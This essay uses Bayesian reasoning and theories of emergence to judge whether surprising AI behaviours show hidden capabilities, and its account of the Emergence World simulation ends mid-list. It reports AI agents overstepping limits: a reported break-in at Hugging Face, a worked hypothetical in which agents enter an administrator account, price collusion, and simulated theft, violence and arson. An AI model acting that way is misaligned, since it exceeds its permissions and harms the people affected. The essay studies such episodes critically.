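# Unexpected emergent behaviour in AI systems as evidence of unforeseen capabilities

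## What an unexpected behaviour could be evidence for

Unexpected emergent behaviour in artificial intelligence (AI) is behaviour that a system's designers did not specify and its observers did not predict. Researchers have reported cases, here called *episodes*, since the 1980s. In one of the better-known episodes, OpenAI's simulated hide-and-seek players learned to exploit quirks of their virtual world. In another, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People cite episodes as evidence that AI systems have abilities their makers do not know about, and sometimes as evidence that later systems will be dangerous. An episode that supports one of these conclusions may give little support to the other.

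### Agents and groups of agents

Many recent episodes involve agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook definition of an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. Most agents of the last few years consist of a large language model, which produces text in reply to text, and a harness, which is ordinary computer code around the model. The harness writes the prompt, sends it to the model, processes the answer, calls outside tools such as a web browser, and feeds the result back to the model for another round, without a person steering each step.

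Suppose a researcher simulates a market with five shops, each run by a different agent told to earn as much as possible for its shop. Every simulated day, the harness shows each agent the other shops' prices and its own profit, and the agent sets a price for the next day. After two hundred days, all five prices are well above the level that competition would normally produce, although no one suggested that the shops should avoid competing. In a *multi-agent experiment* like this one, several agents act in a shared setting and affect one another.

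The outcome is plausible. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper with no experiments of its own, cites market simulations in which agents that each behaved well on their own settled into prices above the competitive level. The paper attributes such results to one model's output becoming the next model's input. If one shop's agent sets a high price on Monday, the other four agents read it on Tuesday, and the first agent reads their replies on Wednesday. A small deviation can grow through these exchanges, and a test of one agent alone would miss this because no other agents would be there to respond.

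### Emergent is one thing, unexpected another

It helps to distinguish "emergent", which describes a system, from "unexpected", which describes someone's beliefs about that system. Writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably.

Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) gives the definition that makes the separation clearest. It concerns systems of many small parts, with a rule that fixes how each part's state changes from moment to moment. A property of the whole is *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, including the starting state, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step and observing the result. Weak emergence contrasts with an older idea, strong emergence, on which a whole has causal powers that do not come from the workings of its parts. Bedau finds that idea "uncomfortably like magic" and of no evident use to science.

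His main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. Its only rules are that a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a step earlier, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. A grid that starts with the R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, soon fills with debris and travelling shapes. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the pattern will grow for ever is to let it run. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

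Bedau holds that even someone with enormous calculating power would need to run the system, going through the same steps as anyone else, only faster. He admits that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut, and bases the claim on empirical support. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that the absence of a shortcut is not enough for emergence, and that the large-scale states must also be compressible, so that a short description captures them. Patternless noise would then not count as emergent, however much work it took to derive.

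The pretend market seems to be weakly emergent under Bedau's definition. The numbers inside the language model, the code of the harness, the starting prompts and the random draws by which the model picks its words together determine every price, yet nobody knows how to work out the prices on day 200 without running the market. The definition allows for the random draws because Bedau treats each random event as one more outside condition. But nearly everything of interest that a language model does would also qualify. Bedau accepts that weak emergence is "the rule rather than the exception" in complex systems, so the label by itself is no reason for alarm.

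A behaviour that cannot be deduced in advance can still be forecast. In the Game of Life, a glider is a five-cell shape that moves diagonally across the grid. For most starting grids, the only way to tell whether a glider will soon appear is to run them. But anyone who runs many random grids will find that gliders appear quickly in most of them, and can measure the proportion. Similarly, a researcher who cannot deduce what the five shops will do can run the market a hundred times and count how often each outcome occurs.

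Another account puts the observer into the definition itself. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test with three conditions for researchers who build lifelike creatures in software and robots:

- *Design.* The designer has described the system in terms of local interactions between its parts.
- *Observation.* An observer who fully knows that design describes the running system in a different, global vocabulary.
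- *Surprise.* The link between the two descriptions is not obvious to this observer, who therefore feels surprise.

People are easily surprised, so the test depends on how hard it is, on reflection, to see how the design produces the behaviour. A simulated ant that only turns left or right according to the colour of the square beneath it passes, because after thousands of moves it starts building an endless straight "highway". A robot with one routine for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles ends up following walls, but it fails because anyone who knows the two routines can predict this. A program of simulated birds, each steering by three simple rules, clearly passed in 1987 because the birds flocked together and flowed around obstacles. Ronald and colleagues allow that by 1999 one could say the same program "no longer passes", because computer graphics had made the technique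 familiar.

In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers also makes weak emergence depend on the observer, by defining it in terms of what is unexpected given the low-level principles. This is a legitimate use of the word, but it is awkward for weighing evidence, since a behaviour could stop being emergent just because someone learned more. It is more useful to call a behaviour *emergent* when it belongs to a whole system, its designers did not specify it, and it arises from training, scale or interaction among parts. Whether it was *unexpected* is then a separate question, which depends on whose expectations are meant.

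Behaviour can be emergent without being surprising, and surprising without being emergent. A knife's power to slice a loaf may well be weakly emergent from the behaviour of its molecules, as Bedau concedes to a critic, but it surprises nobody. Ronald and colleagues mention the opposite case, a bank's accounting program that starts to misbehave. The programmer is surprised, but treats the behaviour as a bug to fix. An AI agent that wipes the wrong folder because someone mistyped a path in its harness is also showing the effects of a bug, however unwelcome the surprise.

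### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A *capability* is what a system can do under some achievable conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports the account Harding and Sharadin give in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, on which a model has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". "Tried" need not mean that the model makes an effort as a person does. On this account, a model can have a capability and still fail because the prompt was confusing, because it lacked a tool, or because its training led it to refuse.

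*Elicitation* means trying to get the best performance a system is capable of, for example through better prompts, more attempts, suitable tools or further training. A genuine success shows that the system can succeed, but a failure is evidence against a capability only to the extent that someone has tried hard to elicit it.

The word "reliably" also matters. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how reasoning emerges in training, distinguishes tasks that a model solves with a stable probability from those it solves by a lucky guess. If a model fails a task in all 128 attempts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is still about 3/128, or 2.3%. A model that fails many times in a row may therefore still succeed occasionally, so a single anecdotal success is compatible with a very low success rate.

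A *propensity* is what a system tends to do under given conditions without being told to. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of an AI system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender. This bias, rather than a lack of skill, makes its assignments worse than they need to be.

They also put the difference into mathematics. For capabilities they start from a standard model in educational testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

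P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply failure gives way to success. When ability equals difficulty the probability is one half, and more ability always helps. Tendencies do not behave like that, because too much can spoil a result as surely as too little. So for a propensity they multiply two such curves:

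P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

In the second formula, θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range in which the system does well, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. If u goes to infinity, so that the tendency can never be too strong, the second formula reduces to the first. For example, a system might have to choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system takes the 1% chance of $500 and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, though both may be able to calculate these averages.

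Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six families of language models towards one end or the other of a tendency. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. This is good evidence that distinguishing propensities from capabilities is useful. But the method also shows that a prompt can readily change a propensity, so a description of what a system "tends" to do is incomplete without the conditions under which it does it.

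Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that an agent's capabilities explain its behaviour least well when it deals with other agents and with people. Their battery of 28 propensities treats cooperativeness and competitiveness as separate, since an agent can be high on both. European regulators also distinguish capabilities from propensities. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code's sources of systemic risk include capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and propensities, such as lawlessness.

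### Four claims

An episode might support any of four claims, here in rising order of ambition:

- *The capability claim:* this system can do X.
- *The propensity claim:* this system does X unprompted.
- *The hidden-abilities claim:* this system has other abilities that nobody has seen.
- *The future-systems claim:* later systems will have more such abilities.

In the example of the five shops, if the records are sound, the experiment shows that these agents, in this arrangement, can keep prices high. Saying that they colluded is an interpretation of what the researcher saw, and a doubtful one if each agent merely copied the previous day's average price. The result is also for the five agents together, and may not hold for any one of them.

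Suppose the prompt warned every agent against "ruinous price wars". The capability claim would still hold, since the agents did keep prices high, but the propensity claim would be much weaker, because the researcher had nearly asked for that result. If the prompt contained no such warning and prices rose in eighteen runs out of twenty, the propensity claim would be well supported for markets much like this one. The result would still be little evidence of how the same agents would behave with fifty shops, or with a human manager reading their messages.

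Seeing the behaviour in eighteen of twenty runs makes it more certain that the agents do this one thing, but adds very little evidence that they have other, hidden abilities. That evidence depends on how thoroughly people had tested the agents beforehand. If a team had spent months testing for exactly this kind of behaviour and found none, then the tests missed it and may have missed other things too. If nobody had ever put the agents in a market, the episode shows only that this behaviour had not been tested for.

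The claim about future systems needs a comparison over time, which no single episode can provide. One would want to know whether older models in the same market kept prices high less often, and whether developers are likely to increase or remove the cause.

These claims are ordered by ambition, but a more ambitious claim does not always depend on the less ambitious ones. A system that does X unprompted can certainly do X. But if a tester asks a system outright for a feat that experts had thought impossible, and it succeeds, the result may be strong evidence of hidden abilities and no evidence of a propensity.

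### Early warnings or the observer's ignorance?

People come to these episodes with one of two opposed attitudes.

An engineering argument supports treating surprises as early warnings. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, compare a mail cart that follows painted lines with an imaginary garbage-collecting robot whose behaviour comes from simulated evolution. The cart's engineer has a theory of how it works and knows where the theory stops applying. The robot's engineer knows that it picks up 72% of the garbage it finds but cannot fully explain how, so she is surprised whenever she thinks about it, even while it works as intended. Without a theory of when the robot will operate safely, only testing can give confidence. Ronald and Sipper therefore want a stringent review of the tests for any product that uses emergent technology before it goes on sale. A surprise after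 release is then a sign that the tests missed something. Bisconti and colleagues extend the concern to groups of agents, where some risks, by their definition, cannot appear in tests of single models.

The opposite view is that surprise is evidence of the observer's ignorance. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Ronald and colleagues quote, asks whether designers are surprised because they analysed the building blocks and their coordination badly. Peter Cariani, whom they also cite, goes further and calls computer simulations "catalysts for emergent processes in our own minds". The flocking birds fit this view well, since the surprise wore off although the program did not change. Some critics have a similar suspicion about the so-called emergent abilities of language models, skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow.

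The sceptics are right that surprise is a fact about the observer, but it can still be useful evidence. When the observers are the people who decide whether a system is safe to release, their ignorance is part of the risk. If Bedau is right, careful thought could not remove all of that ignorance, because weakly emergent behaviour can only be discovered by running the system. However, developers can often run the system in a safe setting first. If they did not, a later surprise is better evidence about their testing than about the system.

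The value of an unexpected behaviour as evidence depends heavily on what the observers expected and how they had investigated the system. Ronald and colleagues suggest that researchers who understand emergence as a departure from the observer's model should write down their expectations before the experiment. Without such a record, it is hard to tell afterwards whether a prediction failed or nobody made one.

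## How far a surprising result should change one's mind

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which an observation should shift someone's belief from one explanation towards another. It is simplest in terms of odds. For two rival explanations H₁ and H₂ and an observation E,

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)].

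P(H₁) is the probability of H₁ before anyone sees E, P(H₁|E) is its probability afterwards, and P(E|H₁) is the probability of seeing E if H₁ is true. The odds after the observation (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it (the prior odds) times the last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose a tester thinks the odds are 20 to 1 against a model being able to solve a certain kind of puzzle, and then the model solves one. If a model with the ability would succeed 80% of the time and a model without it would get the answer 4% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 20, so the tester should now think the odds are even. A colleague who began at 2 to 1 against should end at 10 to 1 in favour. The two still disagree, but the result multiplied both people's odds by 20, and that factor measures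 the strength of the evidence.

### Why improbability alone is not evidence

The odds form of the rule does not depend on how improbable the observation is in itself. Futility Closet's *Lightning Strikes* (2022) recounts a card game in which each of the four hands reportedly held all thirteen cards of one suit. The odds of such a deal are about 1 in 2.2 × 10²⁷. But as Philosophy Now's *On Probability and Life's Little Miracles* points out, every other deal from a properly shuffled pack is exactly as improbable, and card players see those deals all the time without being surprised.

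The village-hall deal is suspicious because other explanations would make it, or at least a report of it, much more probable. Whist players must follow suit, so the pack is largely sorted when it is gathered up, and The Aperiodical notes that a poor shuffle then greatly raises the chance of a perfect deal. According to Futility Closet, a misunderstanding or a false report is vastly more likely than chance. Such reports are also suspiciously frequent. Science News' *Thirteen Spades* (1935) says newspapers carried two or three a year, but if ten million people each play twenty deals a week, one of them should be dealt a complete suit by chance only about once in fifteen years.

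The mathematician Warren Weaver separated rarity from surprise in a 1948 article in *The Scientific Monthly*. His surprise index compares the probability of what happened with the probabilities of the other things that could have happened:

S = (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / pₖ.

The surprise index divides the average probability an observer should expect the outcome to have by pₖ, the probability of the outcome that occurred. All deals of the cards are equally probable, so every deal has an index of 1. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, works through a later result for counts of random events with an average of λ, for which the numerator is roughly 1/(2√(πλ)). If a group of agents sends an average of 100 messages an hour, the numerator is about 0.028. An hour with exactly 100 messages has a probability of only 4%, but its index is 0.7, so it is not surprising. An hour with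 130 messages has an index of about 49.

Weaver's index works well when outcomes differ in probability but fails when they are equally likely. Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation*, gives an example in which someone rolls an ordinary-looking die ten times and gets 1642346124, while someone else rolls another die and gets 5555555555. If the dice are fair, each sequence has a probability of 1 in 60,466,176 and an index of 1, yet almost anyone would suspect the second die.

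In *Probability and Evidence* (1982, reissued 2016), the philosopher Paul Horwich pointed out that people can be surprised by something they had no active expectation about, as they would be if the moon exploded. On his account, an improbable event is surprising only if it substantially lowers the probability of the circumstances that made it look improbable. This happens when some initially implausible alternative would have made the event highly probable. A die that lands on five 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of producing ten fives in ten rolls, which is 21 million times the chance for a fair die. Even if only one die in a million is weighted like that, the odds after ten fives are about 21 to 1 that this is one of them. The sequence 1642346124 is not surprising, because no comparable alternative would have made it highly probable.

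One can always invent an alternative explanation, such as a magician who controls the die and likes the sequence 1642346124. Baras uses cases like this to argue that the rival hypothesis must have some prior probability, and that once it does, Bayes' rule is enough to work out how far to change one's mind, without considering "strikingness" separately. He counts this against definitions of strikingness modelled on Horwich's, and leaves open whether a better definition exists. Relying on Bayes' rule alone would help someone assessing AI episodes, since they would have one less thing to measure. In one of his examples, a rival hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.1% and would make the event 90% probable, while the event's overall probability is 1%. The event raises the rival's probability ninetyfold, to 9%, but the original belief is still 91% probable.

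Baras also derives a limit that helps catch exaggeration. The overall probability of an event is at least the prior probability of a hypothesis times the probability of the event under that hypothesis. Suppose a tester gives a hidden capability a 5% chance of existing and thinks it would produce a certain behaviour 30% of the time. She must then assign the behaviour a probability of at least 1.5%, so she cannot consistently call it a one-in-a-million event.

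Harker, in *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012), argues that Horwich's definition misses important features of surprise. Baras illustrates the objection with the die: if an infallible oracle guaranteed that the die was fair, ten fives would be no less surprising, and perhaps more so, though no rival explanation would be left. It seems right that the fives would still feel surprising but, as Baras replies, one should then conclude that they were a coincidence. *Why throwing 92 heads in a row is not surprising* (2017) denies that even so long a run of heads is surprising. Whoever is right about what counts as surprising, nobody who tests AI systems has an oracle's guarantee, so the rival explanations remain open.

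### Three explanations of one episode

Imagine a group of agents whose job is to tidy up a company's test database. During one run they get into an administrator's account that should have been closed to them. The tester considers three explanations:

- *New capability.* The agents have a skill at breaking into accounts that nobody knew about.
- *Artefact.* Something in the test produced the result, such as a password left in a log file that the agents were reading.
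- *Known abilities in a new setting.* The agents tried a few common passwords, as everybody knew they could, and one of them worked.

Before the run, the tester would have given these explanations probabilities of 5%, 25% and 70%. She thinks a break-in would happen in 30% of runs if the agents had the new capability, in 10% if the test had a fault of this sort, and in 1% if the agents had to rely on common passwords. All six numbers are judgements chosen for illustration.

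She applies Bayes' rule to the three hypotheses by first multiplying each prior by the probability of a break-in under that hypothesis. The products are 0.015, 0.025 and 0.007, which add up to 0.047. She then divides each product by this total to get the posteriors in the fourth column of the table.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of a break-in | After one break-in | Chance of a repeat after repairs | After the repeat |
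|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capability | 5% | 0.30 | 32% | 0.30 | 96% |
| Artefact | 25% | 0.10 | 53% | 0.005 | 3% |
| Known abilities | 70% | 0.01 | 15% | 0.01 | 1% |

The new capability is now more than six times as probable as before, but a fault in the test is still more probable. The break-in is strong evidence for the capability over known abilities, with a likelihood ratio of 30. The ratio over a test fault is only 3, and a fault was five times as probable as the capability to begin with. There is now a one-in-three chance that the capability is real, so people who announce it at this stage will be wrong more often than right, but the chance is too large to ignore.

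The tester next looks for an observation that would distinguish between the two leading explanations. She removes the log file, sets a new password, checks the environment for other leaks and runs the agents again. A fault could now cause a break-in only if her repairs had missed it, and she puts the probability of that at 0.005. The agents get in again, and the probability that they have a new capability rises to about 96%.

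This second result also makes the priors matter less. A sceptic who began with 1% for the new capability and 74% for known abilities would give the new capability about 8% after the first break-in and 82% after the repeat. Someone who began with 20% and 55% would give it 66% and then 99%.

The calculation assumes that the two runs are independent given each explanation, meaning that once one knows which explanation is true, a break-in in the first run does not change the probability of a break-in in the second. This assumption is often false. If the company's staff habitually choose weak passwords, for example, one lucky guess suggests that a second will work too, and the chance of a repeat under known abilities might be 0.30 instead of 0.01. That change alone lowers the final probability of a new capability from 96% to 67%.

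Repeating the experiment without repairing the environment can make a new capability a less likely explanation, even if the result recurs. If the log file is still there, and an environment with such a fault would let the agents in again half the time, a second break-in lowers the probability of a new capability from 32% to 26%. The probability rose to 96% in the repaired environment because the repairs had made the artefact a poor explanation of the second break-in.

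### Striking runs and uneventful ones

So far the tester has reported the one run she did. Published episodes rarely come about like that. Someone runs a system many times, notices the strangest result and writes about it. If an oddity has a 1-in-100 chance of appearing in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing it at least once in 200 runs is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

So a team that does 200 runs should expect to have a 1-in-100 story to tell, even if nothing unusual is going on.

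Suppose the tester did 200 runs and told her manager only that the agents had broken in at least once. At least one break-in is practically certain if the agents have the new capability or the test is faulty, and 87% probable if they have only known abilities. The likelihood ratios therefore fall from 30 and 10 to about 1.15, and the probability of the new capability rises only from 5% to 5.5%.

If the manager asks how many break-ins there were and the answer is one, that is strong evidence against the new capability. Agents with the capability should have got in about 60 times, a faulty test should have let them in about 20 times, and common passwords should have worked about twice. One success in 200 attempts therefore fits known abilities far better than either of the other explanations. The agents might still have a genuine skill that works once in 200 attempts, which might be worrying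 if attempts are easy to repeat. But that is a different hypothesis, and the tester has to give it its own prior and success rate rather than lower the original hypothesis's success rate to fit the result.

Uneventful runs therefore have to count. The general principle is *conservation of expected evidence*: the probability of a hypothesis now must equal the average of its possible probabilities after the next observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. In symbols,

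P(H) = P(E) · P(H|E) + P(not E) · P(H|not E).

In the tester's first run, a break-in had a 4.7% chance of happening and would raise the probability of the new capability to 31.9%. No break-in had a 95.3% chance and would lower it to 3.7%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is 5%, the probability she started with. A large rise in the unlikely case must be balanced by a small fall in the likely one. The small falls add up, and after ten runs without a break-in the probability of the new capability would be down to 0.2%.

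Nobody can design a test that they expect, on average, to strengthen their own view. A worried observer therefore cannot be right to read every break-in as proof of a dangerous skill and every quiet run as proof that the agents are hiding it. If agents that hide their skill are more likely to produce quiet runs, a break-in is evidence against that kind of hiding. Likewise, a sceptic who treats every failure as evidence that the agents lack the skill cannot treat every success as irrelevant.

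### When the true explanation was not on the list

The tester's three posteriors add up to 100% because she assumed that one of her three explanations was true. If all three are false, applying Bayes' rule will not show this. Suppose the chance of a break-in under each explanation were a thousand times smaller, at 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00001. The posteriors would still be 32%, 53% and 15%, because the ratios between the chances would be the same, even though all three explanations would make the break-in nearly impossible.

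In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed a check for this situation. Before comparing the hypotheses, the tester calculates how probable each possible outcome was under the whole model, including the priors. She then adds up the probabilities of all outcomes that were no more probable than the one that occurred. The total is 4.7% with the original numbers, which is low but unremarkable. It falls to about 1 in 21,000 with the smaller numbers, so she should suspect that her list of hypotheses is incomplete.

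Box's check avoids the mistake about card deals because it compares the outcome with its alternatives. If all outcomes are equally probable, the total is 100%, however small each probability is. However, someone who applies the check to every run will sometimes get a low total by luck. Even when a low total isn't due to luck, the check doesn't indicate what the missing explanation might be.

The tester can prepare for a missing explanation by reserving some probability for it in advance. The philosopher Abner Shimony was an early advocate of such a *catch-all hypothesis*, which stands for everything not on the list. Suppose she gives it 5% and scales the other three hypotheses down to make room. To update it, she needs the probability of a break-in if the true explanation is one she has not thought of, and she has no good way to choose that number. If she says 0.01, the catch-all falls to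 1% after the break-in. If she says 0.10, it rises to 10%, and if she says 0.50, it rises to 36%.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson question whether people can make sense of a catch-all, which is whatever remains of the full set of possibilities after one removes those on the list. Someone who cannot describe the missing possibilities seems to have no grasp of the full set either, so it is hard to see what the catch-all means to her. Steele and Stefánsson admit that this argument may prove too much, since people hold beliefs about all sorts of things they cannot specify precisely. They conclude that people may use catch-alls but that rationality does not obviously require them to.

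In practice, a catch-all explanation seems worth including, as long as nobody takes its posterior too seriously. It keeps the probabilities of the listed explanations from adding up to 1, without changing the odds between them. Whatever number the tester picks for the catch-all, the odds of new capability to artefact after the first break-in are still 3 to 5.

Suppose that a week after the first break-in, before any repairs, an engineer mentions that the supplier sometimes replaces the model behind the agents with a newer one without notice. The tester had never considered this explanation. Ordinary Bayesian updating has no step for adding it, because it starts from a fixed list of possibilities and adjusts their probabilities as evidence comes in. Philosophers and economists call the expansion of that list *awareness growth*.

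*Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), proposes that a new possibility should take probability from the old ones without changing the ratios between them. If the tester gives the swapped model a probability of 20%, her three original explanations fall to about 25.5%, 42.5% and 12%. The rule does not determine the 20%. Karni and Vierø reply that this is no worse than ordinary Bayesianism, which does not determine the priors.

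They apply the same rule when someone discovers that a supposedly impossible event can happen. In their example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without knowing that the mosquitoes breeding in the bowls carried yellow fever. The bowls and the disease were both familiar, but nobody had thought of a link between them. Someone who gave the link a probability of zero could not use Bayes' rule to raise it, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero.

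Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism fails whenever the new possibility bears on the old ones. Suppose your partner claimed to be working late, but you see them enter your best friend's house and conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This suggestion makes an affair less likely relative to their simply being warm friends, rather than reducing the probability of every earlier explanation by the same proportion.

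The same can happen when a new idea merely divides up the old possibilities. In another of their examples, a person wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy realises that films also differ in how difficult their language is. She thinks the cinema's owner prefers films with simple language, which she associates with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy.

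A defender of the rule could say that in these cases awareness first grows without changing the ratios, and the person then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing in the examples would prompt the separate learning step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process into two different stages, in which people first revise the set of possibilities and then extend their beliefs to the new set. He argues that no one can properly state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism without an account of the first stage.

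Steele and Stefánsson's objection looks right to methodical assessors because new explanations of AI episodes often reveal something about the test. If the supplier can swap a model without the tester noticing, the tester had less control over the experiment than she assumed, and other faults become more likely too. An artefact should then become more probable relative to a new capability, but reverse Bayesianism forbids changing the ratio between old explanations. A discovery can also remove possibilities, as Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow in a later version of the theory. Keeping the old ratios is therefore a reasonable starting point, but only after asking whether the new explanation favours one of the old ones.

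People also tend to give a new explanation too much weight. They usually think of it because it fits what they have just seen, so the episode is bound to be probable under it. The same was true of the explanation that the magician liked 1642346124. The tester's prior for a swapped model should be the probability she would have given it if the engineer had mentioned it before the break-in.

### Does one surprise make others more likely?

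A tester who meets one thing she had not thought of should not necessarily expect more. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, extend their theory to people who know that their list of possibilities may be incomplete, and find that a discovery can lower, raise or leave unchanged their sense of how much they are missing. As explorers found unsuspected regions of the Earth, fewer remained to find. The discovery of the structure of DNA settled some questions but opened so many others that scientists' sense of their own ignorance grew. Other discoveries leave that sense unchanged. The theory does not determine which response is right in a given case.

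Suppose a system contains some number of hidden quirks, a round of testing has a 5% chance of finding each one, and the developer fixes any that are found. If the tester somehow knows that there are exactly 11 quirks, finding and fixing one leaves 10, so further surprises become slightly less likely.

But suppose she does not know the number. She thinks it equally likely that the developer was careful and left 2 quirks or was careless and left 20, so she again expects 11 on average. If the round of testing finds exactly one quirk, the probability that the developer was careless rises to about 80%, and the expected number of quirks still hidden rises to about 15. If the round finds nothing, the expected number falls to about 7. Finding a quirk leaves one fewer hidden, but it also makes it more likely that the developer was careless, and in this case the second effect is larger.

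The two effects cancel in a case between these. If the tester's uncertainty about the number of quirks follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent rare events, she should expect the same number of quirks to remain hidden whether she has found one or none. If her uncertainty is wider than that, a surprise should make her expect more surprises, and if it is narrower, fewer. People usually know little about how many unexplored behaviours a new AI system has, so their uncertainty should be wide, and those who treat a surprise as a warning of others have the stronger argument. That argument weakens as a system ages and testers learn what kinds of fault it has.

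The argument also applies only to surprises that require a new entry on the tester's list of explanations. If the break-in turns out to be due to a leaked password, she had already listed that explanation and given it a 25% chance. Even events with a probability of 5% should happen about one time in twenty, so their occurrence is no sign that the list is bad. Having to add an entry is better evidence of further gaps, but Karni and Vierø note that inattention sometimes leads people to leave out a possibility they know perfectly well. Such a gap may reflect a hurried tester more than an unfamiliar system.

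Karni and Vierø also separate the probability of unknown outcomes from people's attitude towards them. In one of their examples, a patient chooses between a medicine with a long record and a newly approved one that has done better in tests but might have side effects nobody has imagined. Two patients can agree on how likely such side effects are and still choose differently because only one of them dreads the unknown. Similarly, an alarming episode can make people more afraid of what an AI system might do next without giving them any reason to think that further surprises are more likely. Quantifying that likelihood means estimating the *missing mass*, the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen so far, which requires a count of everything the testers saw, including unsurprising results.

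## Establishing what happened

The tester with the break-in knew what her agents had done because she had run them and kept the logs. Most people who assess an episode have a news report, a few screenshots, or a paper by the people who ran the experiment. Before asking what a behaviour is evidence for, they need to know who wrote the words, what behaviour the prompts and available actions encouraged, how many runs there were, who chose the excerpts, and whether the description includes motives that nobody observed.

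### Who wrote the words

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a social network where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. Within days, screenshots of agents apparently discussing their own consciousness made international headlines.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out that anyone with an API key, a code that gives software access to an online service, could post as a registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, traced several of the most viral screenshots and found that they led to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the platform. An analysis of Moltbook's first three days concluded that it was "fundamentally ambiguous" whether people or agents had written the content.

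A fabricated post, or one that a person typed, is not evidence about AI agents. If an agent wrote about its inner life because a person told it to, the post is not evidence that the agent tends to do so unprompted.

Timing can help separate these cases. When software wakes an agent at fixed intervals, its posts follow a regular pattern, and a person who steps in tends to break that pattern. But a person can write an instruction that the agent carries out on schedule, so regular timing does not prove that the agent chose its own topics.

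The same uncertainty affects studies of Moltbook as a whole. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the platform as an "AI-only society" and finds little sign of a society forming. Agents barely changed in response to feedback, direct exchanges did not make them more alike, and no agent had lasting influence over the rest. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), however, cites work in which agents shifted their content towards whatever attracted upvotes. A person posting through an agent's account might chase upvotes too, so it is hard to settle this disagreement, or the wider dispute over "agent civilizations", without first separating the accounts people post through from those the agents run themselves.

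### What the prompts and the available actions invited

*Seeding* means putting a behaviour that later seems surprising, or a strong hint of it, into an agent's prompts, roles or available actions. A seeded agent can write every word itself and still be doing roughly what someone suggested.

The best-known example is the Valentine's Day party in *Generative Agents* (2023), a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues of 25 agents in a simulated town called Smallville. The researchers wrote the plan for the party, including the time and place, into the description of one agent, the café owner Isabella Rodriguez. They reported this openly, but retellings sometimes make the party sound like the agents' own idea. The researchers did not script what followed. Isabella invited others, the news passed from agent to agent over two simulated days, and five of the twelve agents she had invited turned up.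 The experiment is therefore good evidence that these agents could spread news and meet at an agreed time, but not that any of them would have thought of holding a party.

Seeding is harder to assess in Emergence World, a simulation that Emergence AI announced in May 2026. The company's paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), describes five worlds with ten agents each, which ran for 15 days. Four of the worlds each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Every world had the same ten roles, more than 40 locations and more than 120 tools for actions such as moving and voting.

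Each agent had an energy level that fell constantly, and it died if the level reached zero. Recharging cost "compute credits", and each agent started with three. Agents could earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. They could also pass laws, create new agents and remove existing ones, if at least 70% voted in favour.

The press reported the results as a crime wave. In Desmarais, in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, readers learn that the rules forbade stealing, violence and arson, but not that the company had supplied all three as tools. The prompt also gave the agents reasons to use them:

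- *Violence.* Agents had a need called "influence", which they could restore by asserting social dominance through physical interactions. The prompt listed punching and intimidating alongside kissing and hugging, then added that physical violence was criminal.
- *Theft.* The prompt told agents that they could steal credits, which they needed to stay alive. It called this illegal, risky and not recommended.
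- *Arson.* The description of the tool told agents to use it only if their character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

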